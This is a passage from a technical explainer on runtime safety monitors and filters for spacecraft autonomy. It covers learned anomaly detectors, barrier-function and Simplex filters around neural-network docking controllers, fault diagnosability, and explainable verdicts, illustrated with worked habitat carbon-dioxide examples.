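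False alarms are easier to fix in a written rule than in a learned detector. If a two-second deadline for a heater is too short, an engineer can lengthen it without affecting any other rule. Raising an autoencoder's threshold reduces false alarms of every kind but also makes the detector less sensitive to weak faults on every channel.

The two approaches also give different answers to the four questions about an alarm:

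| Question | Written rule | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the alarm? | the formula and the samples that broke it | a score above a threshold, perhaps with a list of channels |
| Which fault caused it? | known only if engineers wrote a rule specific to that fault | known only if examples or a separate model link the pattern to a fault |
| Why did the spacecraft respond as it did? | engineers assigned a response to the rule | engineers have to assign a response to the alarm, unlike with a learned controller, which chooses actions itself |
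| Why trust it? | proofs, tests and reviews of the requirement | scores on past telemetry, which may not apply to a new satellite or a new month |

Engineers can combine the two. A written rule can make the distinction between commanded and uncommanded resets that the benchmark's algorithms could not. With one sample a second, it could be

always[0,M] ((always[0,60] no reset command) implies always[60,60] no reset).

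The rule is false if a reset happens without a command in the preceding minute. Engineers could use similar rules to filter out alarms about planned events, but a planned event can go wrong, as BepiColombo's burn did. These rules should therefore suppress only alarms about changes that the command normally causes.

An assume-guarantee contract could state the conditions a learned detector depends on, namely that data is arriving on all channels and that the satellite is in a mode the training data covered. If either assumption failed, the monitor would report the contract as inactive, and operators would know not to take the absence of alarms as a sign that the satellite is healthy.

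Engineers can also limit what a learned alarm is allowed to do. An alarm with a high false alarm rate should not shut down a reaction wheel, but it could safely make the computer store more detailed telemetry:

always[0,M] ((always[0,2] score high) implies eventually[0,3] detailed recording on).

A monitor can check that this happens without knowing how the network calculated the score. If people later find the cause in the stored data, they can write a specific rule for that fault, as the Robonaut2 team did after studying the robot's recordings.

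## A safety filter around a learned spacecraft controller

Unlike a learned detector, a learned controller chooses the spacecraft's commands, and one bad thruster command near another spacecraft can cause a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that neural networks are often too complex to prove safe in advance. Engineers can instead check a simple safety filter and put it between the controller and the thrusters, where it overrides any command that would break a safety limit.

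### The Simplex arrangement

A research poster by the company Barron Associates traces this idea to Simplex, a framework that Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto worked on at Carnegie Mellon University starting in the 1990s. A complex controller proposes a command, and a monitor checks whether the command would keep the system safe. If not, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller. Only the monitor, the switch and the backup need certification, so engineers can retrain a neural-network controller without repeating the safety proof.

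The best-known example of a safety filter protects human pilots. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the jet dived from more than 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system calculated that the jet was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

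Designers also have to decide when the backup should hand back control. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the complex controller's commands pass the monitor's safety check again, while a latched filter waits for a separate condition, such as a clear flight path or an operator's approval.

Unnecessary interventions can be as harmful as missed ones. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn off the F-16's collision-avoidance system. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. An onboard network can't turn its filter off, but a filter that keeps interrupting a docking may prevent the spacecraft from completing it.

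### Why obeying a rule now is not enough

Suppose the only rule is that a craft must not touch its target. A 12-kilogram craft with a 1-newton thruster is 100 metres away and approaching at 5 metres a second. It has not broken the rule, but ignoring the effects of the orbit, it needs 150 metres to stop, so a collision is inevitable. From 100 metres, it can stop only if it is moving at 4.1 metres a second or less.

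Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that the rules allow from the safe set, which contains only states from which the craft can keep obeying the rules forever. A barrier function, h, gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In this example, h could be the distance to the target minus the stopping distance, which gives 100 − 150 = −50.

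For a complicated craft, engineers may not be able to work out the safe set in advance. The filter can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the craft's predicted position and check that the manoeuvre breaks no rule. The F-16 system does this with its pull-up.

### A speed limit for docking

Research on automated docking often uses a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches its target. In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), which concerns neural networks that learn docking by trial and error in simulation, the limit is

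speed limit = 0.2 m/s + 2n × (distance − 10 m).

The craft counts as docked at 10 metres if it is moving slower than 0.2 metres a second. The constant n is the rate at which the target circles the Earth. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) sets it at 0.001027 radians a second, or one orbit every 102 minutes. At 100 metres the speed limit is 0.2 + 0.002054 × 90 = 0.385 metres a second. A craft moving exactly at the limit would cover the last 90 metres in a little over five minutes.

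The factor 2n comes from orbital motion. A craft with its engine off can circle its target on an ellipse, and at the closest points its speed is 2n times the distance. The speed limit is slightly higher, so the craft can stay on such an ellipse without using fuel. Safe mode alone would not be enough, because a craft that stopped controlling its path could drift into the target.

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses 4n instead of 2n and does not subtract the 10 metres, so its speed limit at 100 metres is 0.611 metres a second. This higher limit also permits parking ellipses that tilt out of the target's orbital plane.

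### Correcting a command

For the version with 2n, the barrier function is

h = speed limit − closing speed.

The filter lets h shrink by at most a fixed share of its current value each second, here 10 per cent, so it can intervene before h reaches zero. The craft can therefore approach the limit quickly from far below, but only slowly once it is close.

The limit itself falls as the craft moves closer, at a rate of 2n times the closing speed. This uses up some of the permitted change before the thruster adds any speed, which leaves

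acceleration ≤ 0.1 × h − 2n × closing speed.

In one example, the 12-kilogram craft is 100 metres directly behind its target in orbit and moving straight towards it. From this position, the orbit does not immediately change the closing speed, so the formula needs no other terms. The network outputs a command for 0.1 newtons of forward thrust.

| Closing speed | h | Most forward thrust allowed | Thrust the filter sends |
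|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m/s | 0.185 m/s | 0.217 N | 0.100 N |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.085 m/s | 0.094 N | 0.094 N |
| 0.35 m/s | 0.035 m/s | 0.033 N | 0.033 N |
| 0.38 m/s | 0.005 m/s | −0.004 N | −0.004 N |

In the first row the filter does not change the command. In the next two rows it reduces the thrust, and in the last it replaces a forward push with gentle braking. Each time, it sends the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. When there are several limits and three directions of thrust, the filter finds that command by solving a small optimisation problem.

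A Simplex filter would handle the case in the last row differently. If its backup brakes with the full 1 newton for one second, the closing speed falls from 0.38 to 0.30 metres a second. If the filter is unlatched, the network then takes over and thrusts forward again. The spacecraft reaches the limit about ten seconds later, and the backup brakes once more. This repeated switching, called chatter, can wear out thrusters and valves.

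Dunlap and colleagues compared four filters in simulated dockings that started 9.85 kilometres from the target. The main controller was deliberately aggressive and took no account of the speed limits. All four filters kept the craft within them, but the one that simulated its backup and switched to it showed chatter. The computing times, relative to the fastest filter, were:

| | Switches to a backup | Makes the smallest correction |
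|---|---|---|
| Safe set worked out in advance | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Backup simulated on board | 11.31 | 13.33 |

The proof that the thrusters can always enforce the distance-based limit appears to contain a mistake. It compares a thrust of 1 newton with an acceleration without dividing the thrust by the craft's mass of 12 kilograms. When this is corrected, the proof's condition holds only within about 2.9 kilometres of the target, not the 10 kilometres that the study assumes. A separate speed cap of 10 metres per second in each direction probably kept the simulated craft safe farther out, but the proof does not include this cap.

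A thruster that delivers less force than the model predicts could break the guarantee even if the proof is correct. Breeden and Panagou (2021), in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions*, deal with this by assuming the worst disturbance within a known range at every moment. This restricts the craft to a smaller part of the safe set, even when the actual disturbance is weak.

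### Simulations and first flights

Engineers could also try to train a network to obey the limits. In the 2024 docking study, the network loses 0.01 points at every time step for each metre per second over the speed limit. If it speeds by 0.1 metres per second, it therefore loses 0.001 points a step, which it may recover through other rewards. Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, trained a network to turn a spacecraft without pointing it in a forbidden direction. In their randomised simulations, reward design could not guarantee that the network obeyed, but a barrier-function filter could.

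A spacecraft capturing a tumbling satellite must obey many limits at once. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026) turned ESA's guidelines for close approaches into separate filters for the craft's path, orientation and robot arm. The limits include a cone-shaped approach corridor and a ban on the arm hitting the craft's own body. Each filter treats the corrected commands from the filters before it as fixed. This keeps the calculations small, and simulations at various tumbling rates supported the design's safety and speed. However, a later filter can't change an earlier filter's command, so it could be left without a good option.

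A safety filter can prevent a collision, but it can't make a poor controller succeed. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), a simulated craft starts 40 to 110 metres from its docking point, on the far side of a forbidden sphere around the target. A controller passes only if it docks in at least 80 per cent of runs and never enters the sphere. The paper calls its filter "a soft assurance, not a guarantee", because a bad enough controller can still fail to dock. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) relies mainly on a controller that plans around the forbidden zone, and uses a barrier filter only as an extra safeguard.

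Learned controllers have begun to fly in space, but none of the flights described so far involved docking. *LeLaR* (2025) reports what it calls the first successful use of an AI-based controller to point a satellite in orbit. The developers trained the controller in simulation and compared it with the standard controller on the same satellite, InnoCube.

In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that a neural network had controlled a CubeSat's orientation within a single orbit. Safety filters ran at the same time in "shadow mode", calculating responses but unable to carry them out. AFRL gave no figures. Like the replay of Nova Somnium's crash, a shadow test can show when a filter would first have intervened, but not whether its response would have worked.

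Shield AI (2026) reports a test in which the checking system did have to approve commands. Over 24 hours, a satellite executed 189 commands (about eight an hour) that the company's Hivemind software had generated and a separate system, SAFE, had approved. Hivemind balanced imaging tasks against battery charge and spacecraft health for one real satellite and five virtual ones. The count includes only approved commands, so it does not show whether SAFE would have stopped a dangerous one.

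### What a correction can explain

For the last row of the docking table, a filter could record that the speed limit was 0.385 metres a second, the craft was moving at 0.38, the network commanded 0.1 newtons forwards and the filter changed this to 0.004 newtons backwards. An engineer can check every number by hand. If several limits applied, the engineer can remove one at a time and recalculate. If the result changes, that limit contributed to the correction.

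Engineers cannot tell from the record why the network commanded an increase in speed. Fast approaches may have earned it more reward in training, or it may never have been trained at this distance and speed. A wrong reading from a sensor that the filter does not use could also have caused the command. Engineers would need to respond differently in each case, but the filter's record would be the same. AFRL's flight also tested a "watchdog" intended to detect when a network is approaching situations that nobody has verified, which could help if the cause was a gap in training.

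A wrong distance reading can also make the filter's record falsely reassuring. If the sensor reports 150 metres when the true distance is 100, the filter calculates a speed limit of 0.488 metres a second instead of 0.385. The craft could then exceed the real limit with no correction in the record, much as Schiaparelli's software applied its rules to a wrong altitude.

Switching to a backup can be easier for people to understand than a small correction. Hobbs and colleagues report that F-16 pilots trusted the automatic recovery partly because it resembled the manoeuvre they had learned in training. A spacecraft's move to its parking ellipse is similarly easy to understand, but the smallest correction that satisfies several limits at once may be a thrust that no operator would have chosen.

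### Glass Box: six rules for a CubeSat

In June 2026, Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, proposed a filter for the decisions of an AI program on a CubeSat, such as when to analyse an image. It checks each proposed action against six rules:

| Rule | Requirement | If the action fails |
|---|---|---|
| Power | solar power exceeds the load by at least 0.5 W | flag |
| Temperature | between −20 and 70 °C | block |
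| Collision | probability below 1 in 10,000 | block |
| Battery | charge above 20 per cent | block |
| Radiation | expected memory errors below a threshold | flag |
| Confidence | network's uncertainty score no higher than 0.55 | flag |

If Glass Box flags an action, it substitutes a safe default and queues a message to Earth. If it blocks an action, it cancels the command and may put the satellite into safe mode. Seven temporal rules cover longer sequences, including one that requires a report of every flagged anomaly to reach the ground within two orbits.

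In an example from Barma and colleagues, a satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow. Its solar panels produce 4.20 watts, it uses 3.70, and the network proposes searching an image for wildfires, which would use another 0.52. That would leave a shortfall of 0.02 watts, so Glass Box flags the action and postpones it for six minutes, when the panels are supposed to produce more than 4.5 watts.

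Six minutes later, however, the satellite would be three minutes into the shadow and its panels would produce nothing. At the satellite's altitude of 550 kilometres, an eclipse can last about 36 minutes. Even 4.5 watts would not be enough, because the rule requires 3.70 + 0.52 + 0.50 = 4.72 watts. As written, the power rule would flag every action the network proposed during an eclipse, regardless of the battery's charge.

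The battery rule has the opposite weakness, because it checks only the present charge. In the example the charge is 31 per cent, which passes, but with a 15-watt-hour battery the satellite's basic load alone would reduce the charge to about 16 per cent by the end of a 36-minute eclipse. A rule based on a safe set would check whether the charge will last until the satellite is back in sunlight.

Glass Box attaches an "explainability score" to every approved action. The score is the sum of the weights of the rules that the action satisfies, and the weights of all six rules sum to 1. An action must satisfy every rule to be approved, so every approved action scores 1. The postponed wildfire search scores 0.70, but its log entry is more informative because it shows the power rule and the size of the shortfall.

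Barma and colleagues measured nothing on hardware. They describe their results as architecture and analysis, and leave timing tests on an emulated ARM processor to a later paper. They report checking the seven temporal rules with a logic solver and a model checker. They also prove that checking time, counting only the final comparisons, depends on the number of rules and not on the size of the network. But the satellite also has to run the network 20 times to calculate the uncertainty score, which takes longer on a larger network. Nobody has yet shown how often Glass Box would stop a harmful decision or a harmless one.

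### A mission without commands from the ground

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to go much further with a craft called Autonomy-1. After separating from its rocket, the craft is to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground", under the control of an onboard model called Solo (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

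In September, the company announced that it would first try Solo in shadow mode, on its DeepSpace-2 mission in late 2026. The model itself would run in shadow mode, so a bad decision could do no harm, whereas AFRL let its network control the satellite and ran the filters in shadow mode. Engineers could compare Solo's choices with the commands the craft carried out, but if the two differed, they would have to simulate the effect of Solo's choice.

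A mission without ground commands also makes it harder to use a latched backup. A craft on a parking ellipse can normally wait until people on Earth have found the problem and approved a new approach. On Autonomy-1, the craft would have to decide when to return control to Solo. If it did so as soon as the readings looked normal, an intermittent sensor fault could cause the same dangerous command again. With a stricter condition, the craft might stay under the backup's control for the rest of the mission. Engineers on Earth could return control to Solo with a single command, but AstroForge has announced a mission without ground commands.

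## A carbon dioxide alarm worked through: what a monitor can know and explain

Researchers have developed methods to determine which faults a system's readings can reveal, which readings led to a verdict and what would have prevented a violation. The habitat example below uses invented figures and is small enough to work through by hand with these methods.

The habitat has two scrubbers, units that remove carbon dioxide from the air. One normally runs and the other is a spare. If the carbon dioxide level rises above 5,000 parts per million (ppm), the spare has to be running within ten minutes. A monitor takes a sample every two minutes, so ten minutes is five steps:

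always[0,M] (high implies eventually[0,5] spare on).

"High" means that the gas sensor in the cabin reads more than 5,000 ppm, and M is the last time step of the mission. This trace breaks the rule:

| Minute | Reading (ppm) | High | Spare on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,960 | no | no | not yet known |
| 2 | 4,990 | no | no | not yet known |
| 4 | 5,020 | yes | no | not yet known |
| 6 | 5,050 | yes | no | not yet known |
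| 8 | 5,080 | yes | no | not yet known |
| 10 | 5,110 | yes | no | not yet known |
| 12 | 5,140 | yes | no | not yet known |
| 14 | 5,170 | yes | no | false |
| 16 | 5,200 | yes | yes | false |

The check that begins at minute 4 expires at minute 14, two minutes before the spare starts. The record up to minute 14 is enough to settle the verdict, and Amjad and colleagues call such a record a definitive prefix.

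### Two faults, one set of readings

Suppose the fan in the working scrubber fails at minute 0. The crew's breath then adds 30 ppm every two minutes, which produces the readings in the table. The readings would be exactly the same if the fan kept working and the true level stayed at 4,960 ppm, but the sensor drifted upwards by 30 ppm every two minutes.

Starting the spare scrubber doesn't help distinguish a fan failure from sensor drift. If each scrubber removes 30 ppm every two minutes, the reading stays at 5,200 in both cases. After a fan failure, the spare holds the carbon dioxide level steady. If the sensor is drifting, two working scrubbers lower the true level by 30 ppm every two minutes, but the drift raises the reading by the same amount.

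If a failed fan and a drifting sensor give a monitor the same input, it must produce the same output for both. An alarm for a failed fan would then be false when the sensor is drifting, and staying silent would miss a real fan failure. In *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) call two such runs a critical pair and prove that if one exists, no alarm can be both correct and complete. A correct, or sound, alarm occurs only when its condition has occurred, and a complete alarm never misses the condition.

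A second sensor in the cabin breaks the tie:

| Minute | Sensor 1, with either fault | Sensor 2 if the fan has failed | Sensor 2 if sensor 1 is drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,960 | 4,960 | 4,960 |
| 4 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 4,960 |
| 8 | 5,080 | 5,080 | 4,960 |
| 12 | 5,140 | 5,140 | 4,960 |

This works only if the habitat has at most one fault at a time. If the fan has failed and sensor 2 is also stuck at 4,960, the readings match the last column, and the monitor would report a fault in sensor 1.

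What the monitor can observe about each sensor also matters. In an example from Bozzano and colleagues, two sensors feed a device, but the monitor can observe only whether their outputs differ. If there is at most one fault, the monitor can tell from a difference that one sensor is wrong, but never which one.

Engineers may not need to separate the faults. If they would start the spare for either a failed fan or a drifting sensor, they can define a single alarm for "fan failed or sensor drifting", which requires only one sensor. In the same example, a dead generator and a leaking battery share an alarm because the device switches to another power supply in either case.

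### How soon the alarm can come

Real sensors are noisy, so suppose a healthy sensor can be wrong by up to 40 ppm in either direction. While the fan works, a healthy sensor reads between 4,920 and 5,000 ppm. If we still assume at most one fault, the fan must have failed once both sensors have read more than 5,000 ppm.

The noise determines when that happens. Two minutes after the failure, the true level is 4,990 and both sensors could already read 5,030. After four minutes the level is 5,020, but a sensor could still read as little as 4,980. After six minutes the level is 5,050 and both sensors must read at least 5,010. The monitor can therefore detect the failure after one, two or three steps.

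Bozzano and colleagues developed three alarm patterns after talking to engineers in industry:

| Pattern | Completeness | Correctness | Possible for the fan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact delay of d steps | the alarm is on exactly d steps after the condition is true | the condition was true exactly d steps before the alarm | no |
| bounded delay of d steps | the alarm comes within d steps | the condition was true at some point in the last d steps | yes, if d is at least 3 |
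| finite delay | the alarm comes eventually | the condition was true at some earlier time | yes |

The monitor can't give an exact delay because it can't determine precisely when the fan failed. For example, the readings 4,960, 4,975, 5,005 and 5,035 fit either a failure at minute 0, with the later readings 15 ppm too low, or a failure at minute 2, with those readings 15 ppm too high.

The right pattern depends on what the alarm is for. If it triggers a response, engineers need a bound on the delay that leaves enough time to act. A finite delay suits an alarm that records an event for later analysis, such as a battery running completely flat. Once raised, that alarm stays on because it records whether the event has ever happened.

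### What a monitor knows

Bozzano and colleagues express these ideas with a knowledge operator, K. "K(fan failed)" is true at a given moment if the fan has failed in every run of the model that produces the same observations up to that moment. With only one sensor, a run with a working fan and a drifting sensor can always produce the same readings, so K(fan failed) stays false even if the fan has failed.

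A verdict depends on every possible future of the trace, while K depends on every run that could have produced the observations so far.

For a bounded delay of three steps, the fan failure is diagnosable if this formula is true:

always (fan failed implies eventually[0,3] K(fan failed within the last three steps)).

A second formula requires the alarm to come as early as possible and to stay on for as long as the monitor has this knowledge:

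always (K(fan failed within the last three steps) implies alarm).

An alarm that meets this requirement is called maximal. A monitor that always waited six minutes would still be correct and complete, but a maximal alarm would sound after two minutes if the noise allowed it.

K depends on the whole history of observations. For example, if a battery was charged when the device switched to another power source, and it then runs down while unused, it must be leaking. A monitor that used only the current charge would miss the leak, because it would have no record that the battery had been charged.

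A monitor can detect some faults only in certain runs. Bozzano and colleagues give the example of a burnt-out light bulb, which nobody can detect until someone tries to switch it on. They call a fault "system diagnosable" if the monitor can detect it in every run, and "trace diagnosable" in those runs where it can.

The failed fan is trace diagnosable even with one sensor if someone briefly switches off the first scrubber before the spare starts. If the scrubber's fan has already failed, the reading keeps rising by 30 ppm every two minutes. If the fan was working and the sensor is drifting, the rise doubles to 60 ppm because the crew's breath now adds to the drift. The test slightly worsens air quality but needs no additional hardware.

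### Building the alarm automatically

Bozzano and colleagues also give an algorithm that builds the monitor, which they call a diagnoser, from a model and a list of alarms. The diagnoser tracks the set of states the system could be in. After each observation, it removes the states that don't fit and adds those the system could have reached in the meantime. It raises an alarm only if the condition is true in every remaining state.

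With one gas sensor and rising readings, the set of possible explanations always contains both "fan failed" and "sensor drifting", so the diagnoser reports the diagnosis as uncertain. If two sensors both read above 5,000 ppm, only "fan failed" remains. Livingstone would have returned the more likely fault even with one sensor, which can help a crew choose what to inspect first but may send them to the wrong part.

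Engineers do the demanding calculations before launch. Each state added to the model can double the number of possible sets of states, although a system usually reaches only a small fraction of them. The method also needs a model with a finite number of states, so engineers would have to divide gas readings into ranges.

Thales Alenia Space tried the method on a model based on the ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, the spacecraft that carried Schiaparelli to Mars. The model had 11 components and 10 faults. Its 90-bit state allowed more than a billion billion billion combinations, but the finished diagnoser had only 754 states. A model checker confirmed that the diagnoser met its specification. Most of the faults were not system diagnosable, so the engineers could specify useful alarms only because the method also allows trace diagnosability.

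A follow-up project accounted for how long faults take to spread through the spacecraft. Its diagnoser had 2,413 states and covered three faults in each of two inertial units, the type of sensor that misled Schiaparelli's computer.

This is good evidence that the algorithm can handle a realistic spacecraft model. It is weaker evidence about alarms that have to trigger a response, because both projects used finite delays. The first diagnoser had to raise each alarm as early as the observations allowed, but its specification did not require that to be early enough for a response.

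### A proof tree for the verdict

A monitor can explain exactly why the scrubber rule is false, even if nobody can identify the fault. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, presents Explanator2, a monitor that outputs a proof instead of just "true" or "false". Each step of the proof applies a rule that follows the definition of one logical operator. A successor, WhyMon, has separate proof rules for "always", "eventually" and "implies", the operators in the scrubber formula. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, lists these rules.

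A single bad sample makes "always" false, while "eventually" is false only if every sample in its interval fails. Applied to the trace, the rules give this proof tree:

- The whole rule is false because "high implies eventually[0,5] spare on" is false at minute 4.
  - "High" is true at minute 4, when the sensor read 5,020 ppm.
  - "Eventually[0,5] spare on" is false at minute 4.
    - The spare was off at minutes 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14.

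The tree uses one gas reading and six status values. The other nine values up to minute 14, including the gas readings after minute 4, played no part in this violation. The rule would therefore still have been broken if the level had dropped below the limit at minute 6. An engineer who thinks the spare should not have to start in that case has found a problem with the rule.

Lima and colleagues proved in Isabelle that a proof tree for a violation exists exactly when the formula is false. The program that searches for trees is unverified, but a verified checker can examine each tree it produces, much as CopilotVerifier checks each monitor. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, the published code of WhyMon's checker, added support in February 2025 for rules with regular expressions, which describe patterns of events.

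WhyMon can explain rules about many objects at once, such as "in every module, if carbon dioxide is high, a spare in that module must start within ten minutes". Its explanation would name the module that broke the rule. There are infinitely many possible module names, but those that appear in neither the record nor the rule all have the same proof, so one proof tree can cover them.

### Several correct explanations

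A violation can have more than one proof tree. Suppose a stricter rule also requires the hatch to the next module to stay open until the spare starts:

always[0,M] (high implies (hatch open until[0,5] spare on)).

In the same trace, someone closes the hatch at minute 8. The rule is now false for either of two reasons:

- The spare was off at all six samples from minute 4 to minute 14.
- The hatch was closed at minute 8, and the spare had not started by then, as shown by the samples at minutes 4, 6 and 8.

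The second proof is smaller because it needs only four values. Explanator2 looks for a proof with the fewest steps because, as Lima and colleagues argue, small proofs tend to be easier to understand. Here, though, the smallest proof could mislead the crew because it draws attention to the hatch, even though the rule would still have been broken if the hatch had stayed open.

Proofs can also become very long. If the monitor sampled the habitat once a second, the tree for the original rule would need 601 values to show that the spare stayed off for ten minutes. Both tools have an interface for exploring proofs step by step. Testing whether such explanations help people requires experiments like those with Daphne.

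*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) shows where errors can enter before the proof begins. It uses several kinds of rule, including one that, like the scrubber rule, requires a response within a certain number of seconds after a trigger. The system turns radio conversations into propositions, combines them with data on the aircraft's movements and checks the rules. For each violation, it reports the broken obligation and the observations that support the verdict.

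In 1,495 synthetic situations, the monitor's logic gave the expected verdict every time. On real traffic, the complete system reached an F1 score of 0.85 against violations that people had labelled independently. F1 is like the F0.5 score used for satellite detectors but gives precision and recall equal weight. The two tests used different data, so the gap can't be attributed to one cause with certainty. But the test on real recordings also covered the steps that turn speech into propositions, and a mistake there would give the monitor a false premise, even if its proof was valid.

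### What would have prevented the violation

The proof tree shows that the spare was off for too long, but not why. Suppose the habitat's log contains these events:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | The reading passes 5,000 ppm. |
| 8 | After waiting four minutes to confirm the reading, the controller sends the start command. |
| 16 | After warming up for eight minutes, the spare is running. |

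A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have avoided the violation. The simplest way to find one is to edit the trace. Changing "spare on" from "no" to "yes" at minute 14 works, but it only restates what the rule required. Changing "high" from "yes" to "no" at minute 4 also works, because the next check begins at minute 6, which gives the spare until minute 16 to turn on. An engineer learns little from either edit, since neither shows what the habitat could have done differently.

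*Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) therefore uses a model of the system. MITL is another temporal logic with time limits. The model describes each component's states, the actions that move it between them and the time limits on those actions. A cause is a set of actions and delays from the actual run. Changing these while keeping the other actions and delays the same can avoid the violation, and no smaller set is enough. This is called a but-for cause, because the violation would not have happened but for these events.

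In the habitat, the controller's delay is a but-for cause. If the controller had waited two minutes instead of four, the spare would have been running at minute 14. The spare's eight-minute warm-up is also a but-for cause, because a six-minute warm-up would have had the same effect.

Choosing between these two causes requires knowing what each part should have done, because both delays are two minutes too long and the size of the change doesn't distinguish them. If the manufacturer promised a five-minute warm-up, something is wrong with the spare, but if it promised eight minutes, the engineers chose a waiting time that was too long for the rule. An assume-guarantee contract for the spare would record the promised warm-up time.

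Finkbeiner and colleagues find a similar tie in their own example. Two components must never be in a critical state at the same time, and each has to stay there for three time units once it enters. The first enters after one time unit and the second after two, so their stays overlap. The violation would not have happened if either had waited long enough.

A delay can take infinitely many values, so a program can't test them one by one. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead build a new model that contains all the alternative runs, then use a model checker to search for a run without a violation. Their prototype found causes on several standard test problems in what they consider reasonable time.

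### When one cause hides another

In a second run, the controller sends the start command immediately, early enough for the spare to warm up in time. But the crew has left a maintenance lock on the spare, and the habitat is short of power. Both conditions last for the whole ten minutes. The lock blocks the command before it reaches the power manager, which would also have rejected it.

Neither removing the lock nor restoring the power would have prevented the violation on its own, so the but-for cause is the lock and the power shortage together. Yet the power manager never refused anything in this run, because the command never reached it.

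Finkbeiner and colleagues handle this with a definition of "actual cause" based on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's work. After changing a possible cause, the analyst may reset other parts of the system to what they did in the real run. Here, the analyst removes the lock but has the power manager not refuse the command, as in the real run. The spare then starts, so the lock alone is an actual cause. The power shortage is not a cause under this method, because the lock still stops the command when the analyst restores the power. The standard example with this structure has Suzy and Billy both throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first.

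Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, add two other kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of events that guarantees the outcome whatever else happens. A contrastive explanation is the closest alternative run in which the outcome does not occur. Taking the high gas reading as given, the methods produce these answers:

| Method | Answer | Useful for |
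|---|---|---|
| but-for cause | the lock and the power shortage together | finding what has to change |
| actual cause | the lock | finding what stopped the command this time |
| minimal sufficient reasons | the lock alone, or the power shortage alone | finding each condition that would cause the same violation again |
| contrastive explanation | a run with no lock and enough power | planning a repair |

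Each of the four answers is correct under its own definition. An investigator who wants to know who prevented the start needs the actual cause. For a crew making a repair, the contrastive explanation is more useful, because if they remove only the lock, the next start command will fail at the power manager.

The high reading has to be taken as given because the easiest way to satisfy a rule of the form "if this happens, do that" is often for the trigger not to happen. Otherwise the closest alternative could be a run in which the gas never passed the limit, which wouldn't help someone fix the spare.

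These analyses require much more computation than an ordinary monitor. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that even checking a proposed explanation is PSPACE-complete. The check needs only a manageable amount of memory, but every known general method can take time exponential in the size of the problem. Ordinary model checking of temporal formulas is equally hard. This might not matter for a small model of the scrubbers, but the analysis for a whole habitat would probably be run on Earth after the event.

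### The same explanation for a different fault

Each method answers a different one of the four questions about an alarm:

| Question | Method | Answer for the habitat |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered the alarm? | proof tree | a reading of 5,020 ppm at minute 4, and six samples with the spare off |
| Which fault caused it? | diagnoser | a failed fan if both sensors show the rise, or "uncertain" with only one sensor |
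| Why did the habitat respond as it did? | counterfactual cause | in the first run, the long wait or the slow warm-up; in the second, the lock |
| Why trust it? | verified proof checker | the verdict follows from the formula and the recorded values |

The last answer is only partial, because the proof checker doesn't test the 5,000 ppm limit, the sensor or the model of the scrubbers.

The first run shows why an exact explanation of a verdict doesn't explain the physical fault. The proof tree is identical whether the fan has failed or the sensor is drifting. So are the counterfactual causes, because in both cases the controller waited just as long and the spare warmed up just as slowly. But if the fan has failed, the crew is breathing air with 5,200 ppm of carbon dioxide by minute 16, whereas if the sensor is drifting, the air is still at 4,960 ppm and the spare was never needed. Only the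 diagnoser can distinguish the two faults, and only by using the second sensor or switching off the first scrubber as a test.

Even then, the diagnoser's conclusions depend on its model, as Livingstone's did. Suppose the fan works and both sensors are accurate, but the whole crew exercises at once and produces more carbon dioxide than the scrubber can remove. Both sensors then read above 5,000 ppm. If the crew's carbon dioxide output is constant in the model, "fan failed" is the only state that fits the readings, and K(fan failed) is true in the model although the fan is running.

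Engineers can add exercise to the model. When both readings rise, the diagnoser would then report that it is uncertain, which is less satisfying for the crew but correct. It would need another observation, such as the speed of the fan, to give a definite answer again.

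## Daphne and related experiments: whether explanations help people

When a diagnoser reports "fan failed or sensor drifting", someone in the habitat still has to decide what to do. Researchers at Texas A&M University have run a series of experiments on whether a computer assistant improves such decisions, and whether its explanations help. Their assistant is called Daphne-AT, where AT stands for "anomaly treatment". *Daphne* describes an earlier assistant, also called Daphne, for engineers who design groups of Earth observation satellites.

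### How Daphne-AT handles an alarm

Daphne-AT receives live telemetry from a habitat's life-support system and checks whether each value, such as the oxygen level, is within its normal range. If a value leaves that range, the assistant alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and recommends a procedure.

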